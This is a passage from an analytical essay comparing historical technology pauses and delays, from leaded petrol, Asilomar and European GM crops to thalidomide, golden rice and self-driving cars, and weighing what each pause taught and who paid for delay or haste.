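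In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, as long as the states regulated how people handled the fuel. But its members admitted they had studied few people for a short time. They warned that wider use might eventually cause less obvious chronic disease, said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse", and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress to pay for it.

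Ethyl, rather than the government, continued the study through its medical adviser, Robert Kehoe, and for about 40 years hardly anyone else examined the question. Bridbord and Hanson (2009) recall in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* that when the Environmental Protection Agency first proposed a health-based limit on lead in petrol in 1972, one of its officials struggled to find scientists who would support the proposal in public. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that more than 170 million living Americans had high lead levels as small children, and that by 2015 lead had lowered the population's IQ by a total of 824 million points, or between two and three per person. Petrol was a major source of that lead, though old paint and water pipes also contributed.

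The critics in this case were right, and they got both a pause and an independent study. The study failed because seven months of tests on men could not reveal a harm that builds up over years and falls mainly on children. Doubling the pause would probably not have changed the result. Yearly measurements of lead in city air and children's blood might have changed it, and scientists could have made them while the fuel was on sale.

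Someone could also have compared lead with the alternatives. Kovarik shows that General Motors knew of other ways to stop knocking, including blends with alcohol or benzene, but its executives told the conference there were none. The organisers had planned to hear from people with rival additives but decided at the last minute that this was outside the conference's scope. The alternatives had drawbacks. A penny's worth of lead treated a gallon, whereas alcohol had to make up 10% to 20% of the fuel, and benzene is also poisonous. But nobody weighed those drawbacks against the danger of lead, and the committee was not told to.

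### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

Half a century later, scientists working on recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms, asked for a pause in their own research. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how one of Berg's students mentioned the plan on a summer course and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack was afraid that tumour genes would end up in *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and Berg put off the experiment.

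By 1973 other researchers had used the new methods to move genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the dangers, and the academy gave the task to Berg. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until they had a better idea of the hazards or a good way to stop the molecules from spreading. One type would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they lacked. The other would link genes from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For a third type, which put animal genes into bacteria, the paper asked only for caution. The 11 signatories admitted that they were worried about a possible risk that nobody had demonstrated.

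Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, say that scientists everywhere complied with the deferral. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists. They still knew little about the hazards, but they had worked out how to contain them. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria. At one safety level in the rules that followed, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. Most participants agreed to resume the research under strict safeguards, ending the deferral after about seven months. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work in the United States, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976 that still banned some experiments.

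Scientists learned most about the risk after the pause, while working under the NIH guidelines. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the guidelines included a procedure for amending them, and that within a few years experience showed the dangers to be minimal. Researchers also discovered that species exchange genes in nature. By 1995 they had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and most of the work was no longer regulated.

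The warning was therefore close to a false alarm, and the pause prevented no known harm. It produced rules that officials could relax as evidence came in, and Berg and Singer think the scientists' openness helped them avoid a restrictive national law. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, is less sure that this openness calmed people, since about five years of angry hearings and lawsuits followed Asilomar.

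Some of the angriest hearings took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a laboratory for the riskier experiments. Some Harvard biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who disliked the university, warned that a Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory. In July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments in the two highest-security classes, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

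The council also set up a citizens' board to study the question. Sullivan (1976), the city manager, explained in a letter that he had rejected a panel of supporters and opponents because each side would spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a panel of scientists because the dispute was among scientists. He chose nine residents, including a nun who worked for a local hospital, a structural engineer, two doctors and a former mayor. They could hire consultants, question the universities' safety committees and ask to see plans of the laboratories.

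The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. In December it agreed unanimously that the research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines and some additional rules. The council made these law in February 1977. The Cambridge City Council ordinance required every institution to train its laboratory staff, write a safety manual and submit it to a new city committee, which still exists. Cambridge Day (2026) reports that eight other cities and two states passed laws of their own, and that 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge. A city official says that clear local rules helped to attract the first of them, though two famous universities were probably a bigger attraction.

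A voluntary pause can alarm people even though it is meant to reassure them. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the rules for companies, recalls that many people took the scientists' pause as an admission that the work was dangerous, since otherwise nobody would have agreed to stop.

The organisers of Asilomar deliberately left ethics off the agenda. Berg and Singer say there was too little time and the genetic engineering of humans was still too speculative. The omission made it easier to reach agreement in four days, but it also meant that the pause did not address objections to genetic engineering itself.

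### Genetically modified crops in Europe, 1998–2004

Opponents of genetically modified crops had more success in Europe. In 1996 the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to humans through beef, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. American shipments of genetically modified soya reached European ports the same year. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and consumer groups campaigned against the new crops, and supermarkets began to remove genetically modified ingredients from their own-brand products.

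The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops after 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block every application until the EU had rules for labelling the crops and tracing them through the food supply. No law imposed the halt, and officials kept accepting applications without deciding on them.

Europeans learned a good deal in the meantime, above all from an experiment in Britain. The government and the biotechnology industry had agreed that farmers would not grow herbicide-tolerant crops commercially until scientists had tested their effect on wildlife. In about 200 fields of beet, oilseed rape and maize, researchers planted half of each field with a modified variety and half with an ordinary one. They published the first results in October 2003. The modified beet and rape had fewer weeds and weed seeds, which birds and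 insects eat, but the modified maize had more. These differences came from the weedkillers farmers used with each crop and had little to do with the altered genes.

The halt ended because the EU met the five countries' demand. New laws required labels on any food with an ingredient that was more than 0.9% genetically modified, and they took full effect in April 2004. The next month the European Commission approved imports of a modified sweetcorn after national ministers failed to agree. The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 its panel found that the EU had delayed approvals without justification, but it did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

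The approvals process started again, but hardly any new crops reached European fields. EU farmers still grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998 and grown mostly in Spain. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 25 years of EU-funded research by more than 500 independent groups and concluded that genetically modified crops were no riskier in themselves than conventionally bred ones. This changed few governments' votes. Since 2015 EU countries have been able to ban cultivation without claiming any danger to health or the environment, and more than half have done so. Europe still imports large amounts of modified soya to feed its livestock.

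So the critics obtained labels, which give shoppers a choice, and a lasting barrier to cultivation. Whether the barrier was an improvement depends on their concerns. The evidence weighs against fears about food safety, but safety research could never have satisfied critics who objected to a few companies' control over seed. Opponents of the halt add that Europe's example discouraged poorer countries from approving crops such as golden rice, which supplies vitamin A.

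Britain came closer to acting on what it had learned. In March 2004 the government followed the results of its field trials, accepting genetically modified maize and rejecting the modified beet and oilseed rape. A few weeks later Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it, saying the government's conditions had made it uneconomic.

### Research on dangerous viruses, 2014–17

In 2011 two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Experiments that give a virus new abilities are called gain-of-function research. Supporters said this research would help scientists recognise a dangerous strain in nature. Critics, led by the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thought an accident could start the pandemic that the research was supposed to prevent. In 2012 flu researchers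 agreed among themselves to pause this work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

American government laboratories had a series of accidents in 2014. Dozens of workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. In October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals, and asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten of them continue. It did not apply to private funders or other governments.

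An official advisory board spent the pause deciding what the policy should be. It hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to compare risks and benefits, and held two public meetings through the National Academies. In a report of about 1,000 pages, Gryphon estimated how much worse an outbreak of an altered strain would be than one of a natural strain. But the two sides most needed to know how often a virus would escape, and Gryphon couldn't estimate that because nobody had collected good data on accidents and human error in laboratories.

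In 2016 the board recommended extra review for a small group of experiments. The government adopted a review process in December 2017 and resumed funding the same day, ending a pause of just over three years. In 2018 officials approved new bird flu work at the two laboratories that had started the dispute, but did not announce it. The public learned of the approval from *Science* magazine the following year. Only a handful of projects went through the full review in its first five years.

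A pause also depends on who decides what it covers. In 2016 NIH officials decided that the pause did not apply to bat coronavirus experiments the agency was funding in Wuhan through the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance, as long as the researchers reported any altered virus that grew much better than the original. The viruses in those experiments were too distantly related to the one behind COVID-19 to have caused the pandemic. But the decision later damaged trust in the whole process, because the officials who made it worked for the agency that paid for the research.

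The government issued a broader policy in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy. Those officials would have had more evidence to work from if the first pause had produced better data on accidents.

### Mirror life

Some scientists now want to stop the development of mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things can take two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth builds proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA with a right-handed sugar. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

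In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extremely dangerous. They included two Nobel laureates and several people who had hoped to build mirror cells. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without setting off their usual defences. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect it. The scientists thought building one would take at least another decade.

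Scientists discussed the proposal at meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore in 2025, and a bioethics committee that advises UNESCO recommended a worldwide moratorium. Nobody is known to have made a mirror cell. No treaty forbids making one, so in 2026 the restraint still depends on researchers and their funders. Cambridge Day listed mirror life among the modern parallels to the city's 1976 hearings.

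Supporters of the moratorium want to keep making individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. They agree less about where to stop. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins in a cell, would make such drugs easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror organism. Some chemists think the danger is too remote to justify limits on such work.

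Stopping now causes unusually little disruption because no company sells mirror bacteria and no patient depends on them. The moratorium therefore mostly avoids the entrenchment that made leaded petrol so hard to remove. It is hard to see how anyone could safely test whether mirror bacteria are dangerous, since the obvious test is to build them. Scientists have to reason from what they know of immune systems and from experiments on mirror molecules, which cannot multiply.

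### How often do people give up a technology?

Mirror life would not be the first technology that people chose to forgo. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, began collecting cases of what it calls resisted technological temptations. These are technologies that people held back from even though somebody had a strong reason to build or use them. Its cases include experiments in cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, and nuclear power. Katja Grace, the group's founder, adds human cloning and genetically modifying human embryos. She points out that many countries avoid these without an elaborate agreement, because scientists, funders and the public disapprove of them.

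The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often societies deliberately pause a technology. An abandoned technology may leave only a few files, often secret if the project was military, while one that spreads leaves products and companies and attracts historians. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked, so they overlook the decision to stop.

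Many of these technologies might have failed even without a pause. In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner after protests about noise and damage to the atmosphere. Britain and France built Concorde, but only 14 of the planes carried paying passengers, and the two countries never came close to recovering the development cost. The American airliner would probably have failed commercially a little later if the protests hadn't stopped it. Human cloning might also have gone largely unused without a pause, since few people want it.

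One way to test the objection is to look at places that did not hold back. American, Brazilian and Argentine farmers took up modified soya and maize very quickly, so Europe did give up something that many of its farmers would have bought. Few of the other cases offer such a clear comparison. Maas's argument could also support either side, because a hidden record of abandoned projects would include commercial failures as well as acts of restraint, in unknown proportions. The catalogues are good evidence that a useful technology does not have to spread, but they can't show how often deliberate restraint succeeds.

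A government can also promise restraint without practising it. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) discusses Asilomar, which scientists organised, alongside the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between governments that came into force a month later. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. Molecular biologists had less to gain from cheating and were more likely to be caught, since they publish their methods and depend on public grants.

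### Why did some pauses achieve more than others?

Here are the pauses side by side.

| Pause | Length | What would end it | Who studied the risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, US | Over 9 months | A committee's report, due within about 7 months | Seven independent scientists, then the industry | Rules for handling; the fuel spread for decades |
| Recombinant DNA | About 7 months | Better knowledge of the hazards, or a way to contain them | The researchers, then the NIH | Strict rules that officials later relaxed |
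| Recombinant DNA, Cambridge | About 7 months | A citizens' recommendation | Nine residents | A local law and a permanent committee |
| Modified crops, EU | Over 5 years | Laws on labelling and tracing | Many publicly funded teams | Labels; hardly any new crops grown |
| Virus research, US | 3 years 2 months | A new funding policy | Consultants and an advisory board | Extra review for a few projects |
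| Mirror life | Since December 2024 | Compelling evidence of safety | Scientists in several fields | Nobody has built it |

People learn from a pause only if somebody has chosen a question and has a way to answer it, and experts can draft a policy without doing either. How much people learned did not depend mainly on how long they paused. The British field trials gave a usable answer in three growing seasons, while three years of argument about viruses left the central number unknown.

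The independent study in 1925 did not help enough because its deadline suited the manufacturer. A lack of evidence favours going ahead when a pause ends on a fixed date, but favours waiting when the pause ends only once somebody has met a condition. The scientists who paused recombinant DNA work avoided both a fixed deadline and a long wait by agreeing to resume once they either knew how dangerous the molecules were or could contain them. Assessing the danger would take a long time, but they could learn to contain the molecules quickly.

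Critics also need a recognised role in the decision. Henderson and Hamilton had one day in Washington and no role afterwards. In Cambridge, people outside the universities could demand documents, and their recommendations became law. In the European Union, a few hostile governments could block every approval, which gave critics so much power that they had little need to persuade anyone. The research that might have settled the safety question hardly affected the votes.

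Leaded petrol and recombinant DNA differed most in what happened after work resumed. Both pauses ended with experts saying that the work could go ahead for now and that somebody should continue to study it, but only the NIH could make sure that the study continued. The NIH could withhold money from any laboratory that broke its rules, and it kept revising those rules for years. The Surgeon General had no such power over Ethyl and no budget to continue monitoring.

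An important weakness of this comparison is that recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly harmless, so the NIH never had to tighten its rules against a profitable industry. Nobody knows whether it would have managed to if the experiments had made people ill. The British field trials are a better test in one respect, because the scientists found a problem with two of the three crops and the government acted on it. But those crops were not yet on sale in Britain, so no British farmer had to give them up.

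## What does delay cost, and who pays?

The pause in recombinant DNA research did patients little harm, because it lasted about seven months and no treatment yet depended on the work. But delaying a medicine that works can kill people. The harms of delay and haste are easiest to compare for medicines, because countries often decide on the same drug at different times.

### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness. The law let a company start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, who had just joined as a medical reviewer, repeatedly objected that the evidence of safety was inadequate. The FDA's own history says the company put constant pressure on her. In November 1961, after doctors in several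 countries reported deformed babies, the German manufacturer stopped selling the drug. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* reports that Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application four months later.

Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, and half of them died, according to BBVA OpenMind's *Frances Oldham Kelsey, the Heroine Who Blocked Thalidomide* (2023). WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports more than 2,500 cases in Germany and 17 in the United States, where some mothers had bought the drug abroad or received samples that Merrell gave to doctors.

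Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide plausibly spared a few thousand American babies, though nobody knows the exact number. The United States had about four times as many births as West Germany, so the German rate would have meant roughly 10,000 American cases. But Americans would have been able to buy the drug for only about one year before the German withdrawal, whereas Germans had bought it for four.

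Kelsey had not foreseen that thalidomide would cause birth defects. She first worried about gaps in the company's data, then about reports of nerve damage in British patients, and only then asked for proof that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Her delay worked because women elsewhere were already taking thalidomide, and the birth defects in their babies revealed the danger. If every country had waited without testing the drug on pregnant animals, they might have learned very little.

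### The drug lag

In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval of new drugs and required companies to prove that they were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the effects in 1973. Companies had introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many drugs the later market would have attracted under the old law, and attributed the shortfall to the stricter one. He estimated the value of the missing drugs from the demand for earlier ones, then subtracted what patients saved by not buying ineffective drugs. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reports that he found the law had not reduced the share of ineffective drugs, and that its net cost was $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the withheld drugs could have prevented.

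The fall in new drugs is too abrupt to be a coincidence, but the law probably did not cause all of it. British companies, which faced looser rules, also began to get fewer new drugs for their research money, though the decline was smaller. Eight years is too short to show how often the stricter law prevented a disaster on thalidomide's scale, since such disasters are rare.

In the 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many drugs reached American patients years after they reached British patients, a delay that became known as the "drug lag". He estimated that one of these drugs, the heart drug practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then discovered that practolol could badly damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Related drugs were later found to save lives after heart attacks, but the FDA did not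 approve one for that purpose until 1981. The delay protected Americans from practolol, but it also led to the deaths of many people whom a related drug would have saved.

Some of the lag came from applications waiting for a reviewer. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers with the money, and decisions became much faster. This kind of delay leads to deaths without producing any new information about the drug. In 2020 governments cut another kind of delay by paying for covid vaccine production to start before the trials had finished. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, finds that the accelerated approval had unprecedented net benefits, for the economy as well as for health. He also includes a harm that earlier calculations left out: many people waiting for an approved treatment turn to unapproved ones that may be useless or unsafe.

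### How much caution does each disease deserve?

A regulator can approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. By convention, American drug trials allow an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) ask what threshold would do the least total harm. They weigh the harm from each kind of mistake using national data on how much death and disability each disease causes.

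In the working-paper version, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, is 27.9%, more than ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the usual threshold is too lax.

Suppose companies test 100 worthless drugs and 100 good ones, in trials large enough to detect a good drug 80% of the time at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

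| Threshold | Worthless drugs approved | Good drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2 or 3 | 20 |
| 27.9% | 28 | 1 |

With the looser threshold, regulators approve about 19 more good drugs and about 25 more worthless ones. This is worthwhile if missing a good drug does at least 1.4 times as much harm as approving a worthless one. It surely does for a dying patient with no alternative, but it may not for someone with a mild condition. The calculation leaves out some effects of a looser threshold, such as making it harder for doctors to know which approved drugs to prescribe.

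FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) cites an early version of this research under a subheading that calls the FDA "far too conservative", but that is only half of the result. Because the agency applies the same caution to every disease, it is too strict with some drugs and too lenient with others. Speeding up approvals across the board would make the leniency worse.

### Dearer electricity in Japan

After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan's other reactors closed for routine inspections, and most did not reopen for years. Power companies burned imported gas, coal and oil instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used regional differences in price increases to estimate how much households cut their electricity use and whether more people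 died in very cold weather as a result. They attribute at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. Their data cover 21 cities with 28% of the population, so if the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total was about 4,600.

They compare this with the deaths from the accident. Nobody had died of radiation by then, though one projection put the eventual deaths at about 130. They also cite a count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. About 50 ill and elderly people died while being moved, but the count also includes people who died after months away from home. On these figures, the shutdown killed more people than the accident did.

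But the shutdown could not undo that accident, so the deaths it caused should be compared with those from future accidents it might have prevented. If another accident would have killed about 1,360 people, the shutdown would have had to prevent more than three such accidents in four years to save more lives than were lost because of it. If an accident near a large city would have killed 46,000, a 10% chance of one in those years would have been enough to justify the shutdown. Few engineers would put the risk that high, but Japan's regulators had just learned that they had badly underestimated tsunamis.

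The shutdown may not explain the whole price rise, because world fuel prices were high and the yen fell in 2013. The government also urged people to save electricity, so some may have left the heating off for that reason. But the estimate would be higher if it included deaths from the smoke of the extra coal and oil.

Public distrust helped cause this delay, since local governments would not agree to restart reactors that could have been running. The country used the time to set up a new nuclear regulator in 2012, which issued stricter standards the next year, and to build higher sea walls at its plants. Still, regulators could have inspected the safest plants first and reopened them sooner, or the government could have paid the heating bills of old people in cold regions.

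### Golden rice

Each year 250,000 to 500,000 children go blind because they lack vitamin A, and more than half of them die within a year. Golden rice contains two added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life because of a ten-year delay from 2002.

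The estimate starts from the 2.3 million years of healthy life that India was losing each year to vitamin A deficiency. In the pessimistic scenario that Wesseler and Zilberman use, golden rice would eventually save 204,000 of those years annually, or about 9%. A ten-year delay loses the equivalent of ten years of that benefit, which is 2.04 million years of healthy life, or 1.4 million after discounting future years at 3%. Part of this loss would come after the decade of delay, because farmers would have taken up the new seed gradually, although Wesseler and Zilberman describe the loss as falling within the decade.

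They also try to measure how much the opposition mattered. Suppose the programme is worth N to the country, but officials fear a further cost, G, that may be imaginary. Approving the rice at once is worth N − G. If they wait, they go ahead only if the fears prove unfounded, which has probability q. With a discount rate μ, and a yearly chance h that the question is settled, waiting is worth:

qN × h ÷ (μ + h)

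Wesseler and Zilberman estimate that approving Golden Rice in India would have been worth $2.76 billion, before subtracting any costs officials feared from it. Under their assumptions, waiting was worth $1.07 billion. Officials who preferred to wait must therefore have feared that approval would cost at least $1.7 billion, the difference between the two. Wesseler and Zilberman call this figure an indicator of the opposition's economic power.

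This reasoning works only if India had a rice to approve. Wesseler and Zilberman chose 2002 because breeders expected to have commercial varieties by then. The 1999 prototype contained only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and lines with up to 35 micrograms came in 2005. Anthropologist Glenn Stone and rice researcher Dominic Glover found little evidence that activists were to blame for the delay, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*. Stone said in the World Economic Forum's *What's stopping genetically modified golden rice from feeding the world?* (2016) that the rice had not succeeded in Philippine test plots and that nobody had yet submitted it for approval.

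Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, reply that regulation was one reason the breeding went slowly. Because regulators approve each genetic insertion separately, breeders picked one and crossed it into local varieties, although testing several in parallel would have been quicker. This is a fair point, and it makes critics partly responsible because they had asked for such rules, but it does not show that a good rice would have been ready in 2002.

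Critics have clearly caused the more recent delay. The Philippines allowed farmers to grow golden rice in July 2021. In October 2022, petitioners led by MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, asked the Supreme Court to stop the planting, Journal News reports. The Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, according to PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local variety. The court wanted proof of safety first, according to GMWatch's *All commercial propagation of golden rice and Bt eggplant must be stopped*. The Supreme Court was still reviewing that decision in December 2025, Manila Bulletin (2025) reported.

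Even after approval, golden rice helps only the people who eat it. Stone points out in *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2020) that many families whose children lack vitamin A have no land for rice, and that families in the mountains won't plant a lowland variety. *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026), published by ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology, reports that in a survey of 333 Filipino adults, the best predictors of willingness to eat golden rice were reliable information and confidence that shops would stock it. Vitamin capsules and fortified foods also compete with the rice. Wesseler and Zilberman accept that golden rice would be unnecessary if affordable alternatives reached everyone, but those alternatives don't reach everyone in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

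The delay has probably led to deaths, since the rice is cheap and its critics have not shown that it harms anyone. The figure of 1.4 million is best read as the loss from a ten-year delay to a finished product that India was ready to distribute. India had no such product in 2002, and activists caused only some of the delay.

### Self-driving cars

Human drivers killed more than 37,000 people on American roads in 2016. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled 500 possible futures to compare releasing self-driving cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect.

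| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety on release, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Year they become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Years until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saves 520,000 more lives. The cars improve faster in that scenario because they learn from driving, but they reach near-perfection only five years sooner. Most of the gain comes from starting to replace human drivers 20 years earlier. In the long run, early release did at least as well as waiting in all 500 futures. (Kalra's husband was running a self-driving vehicle company at the time, though RAND says this did not influence the work.)

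No American could buy a fully self-driving car in 2020, mainly because nobody had built one good enough. Federal guidelines were voluntary, and several states were eager to host tests. So it would be wrong to blame critics or regulators for the lives lost since then.

A rule to release the cars once they are 10% safer would also be hard to apply, because there is no accepted way to show that a car has reached a given level of safety, as RAND concedes. Americans drive about 85 million miles for every road death. For a 50% chance of proving a 10% improvement in the death rate with 95% confidence, a fleet would need to drive about 23 billion miles, a distance over which human drivers would cause about 270 deaths. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates would give an answer sooner.

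The limited injury data look good. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and in a comparison it published in 2025, they had far fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers did in the same places. The researchers work for Waymo, and its taxis had driven mostly in warm cities that it had mapped in detail. Still, the results support RAND's belief that such cars can save lives. They don't show what would happen if companies released cars that are barely better than people, because Waymo spent years driving with safety staff on board and then expanded one area at a time.

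RAND's model also leaves out public anger, which Kalra thought could stop the industry altogether after a bad crash. Something like this happened to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In October 2023 one of its driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, partly because the company had not been open about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis the next year. Waymo kept operating. Kalra concluded that the right time to release driverless cars is probably when they are somewhere between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect.

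### Whose deaths get noticed?

Thalidomide's victims could be identified, but people who die waiting for a good drug can't be, because their death certificates record the disease and nobody can say which of them the drug would have saved. FEE calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard". The same is true of a pensioner who dies in a cold flat in Japan. Regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because they may have to explain to Congress why they approved a bad drug but usually hear only from the manufacturer when they delay a good one.

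The people spared by a delay are just as hard to identify, since no woman knows that she would have taken thalidomide. Kelsey became famous only because the harm in other countries showed what would have happened. If every country had refused the drug, she might have been remembered as a bureaucrat who kept a good sedative from mothers who needed it. According to *Thalidomide*, the decision to publicise her role was a key reason the near miss led to a stronger law.

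Some kinds of harm from products are much easier to notice than others. Thalidomide caused a rare and unmistakable injury within months. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common anyway, and stayed on sale for five years. Leaded petrol lowered children's intelligence by a few points each, too little for any parent to notice. When the harms are slow or common, haste has hidden victims, just as delay does. The bias towards caution that critics of the FDA describe is therefore strongest for sudden, unusual injuries. For harms like lead poisoning, the bias can favour haste, because the profits are easier to see than the victims.

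### Who loses, and who speaks for them?

Delay and haste usually hurt different people.

| Technology | Who loses if it comes late | Who loses if it comes too soon |
|---|---|---|
| New medicines | Patients with no good treatment | Patients it injures, and their unborn children |
| Restarted reactors | People who can't afford to heat their homes | People who live near a reactor that fails |
| Golden rice | Children with poor diets | Farmers whose buyers refuse modified rice |
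| Self-driving cars | People whom human drivers will hit | People whom the new cars hit, and taxi drivers |

People who will be hit by a human driver next year don't know it yet, so they can't organise and go to court together the way people who live beside a reactor can. Wesseler and Zilberman observe that the people who would benefit from golden rice had no campaigners as powerful as its opponents. Scientists spoke up for the rice, but the children who lacked vitamin A could not join the argument.

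People harmed by delay do speak up when they know what they are waiting for. In October 1988, more than a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters and demanded faster access to experimental drugs. Many were dying and had read the trial data. They too were critics, and they changed how the agency works. It gave patients earlier access to unproven drugs and began to approve some on early signs of benefit, with further trials to follow.

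More often, a company speaks for the people who are waiting because it wants to sell them something. That helps patients if the drug is good, but a company can press just as hard for a harmful drug, as Merrell did for thalidomide. Golden rice had no such seller because its developers offered the technology free to poor farmers.

People harmed by haste are not fully represented either. Unborn children had no say about thalidomide, and most of the children who breathed lead in the 1950s had not been born when the 1926 committee reported. They depended on officials and scientists such as Kelsey and Alice Hamilton to protect their interests. Opponents of golden rice included small farmers whose livelihoods were at stake, but also European campaigners whose children got enough vitamin A from ordinary food. The European halt on modified crops cost European shoppers very little. If it discouraged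 poorer countries from approving golden rice, as opponents of the halt say, it harmed families there who had not chosen it.

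## Who gets to use the time that a slowdown buys?

Parents worried about lead in the air and a company worried about a new competitor can both ask a government to delay a technology. Advocates of slowing technology assume that people like the parents will use the extra time, and that the technology will improve as a result. Opponents reply that incumbents will use the time first, because they already have lawyers, lobbyists and friends in office.

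### What did the guilds do with their power?

Medieval guilds, the associations of master craftsmen that controlled a trade in their town, had considerable power to delay new technology. Campanella's *Managing the AI Backlash* describes how guilds banned members from using new processes, boycotted goods from places that allowed them, and petitioned rulers for laws against them. In fifteenth-century Cologne, the masters of the linen-twisters' guild banned horse-driven twisting wheels because they feared horses would take their jobs. But guilds mainly fought devices that replaced labour, and were generally open to ones that helped their members do better work or tie up less money in materials. So guilds did steer technology, much as critics hope to, but in ways that suited their members.

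Campanella exaggerates one case, blaming scribes' guilds for keeping the printing press out of wide use until the eighteenth century. By 1500, printers in more than 200 European towns had produced millions of books.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr considers it rational for master craftsmen to resist new machines. A master has spent years learning a skill and has paid for tools, and a new machine can make both worthless. Customers will buy the cheaper product, so the master cannot win in the market and turns to politics. Masters have an advantage in politics because each of them could lose a living, while each of the thousands of customers would save only a few pennies. Delay benefits incumbents even if nobody learns anything from it, because they keep earning income at the old price.

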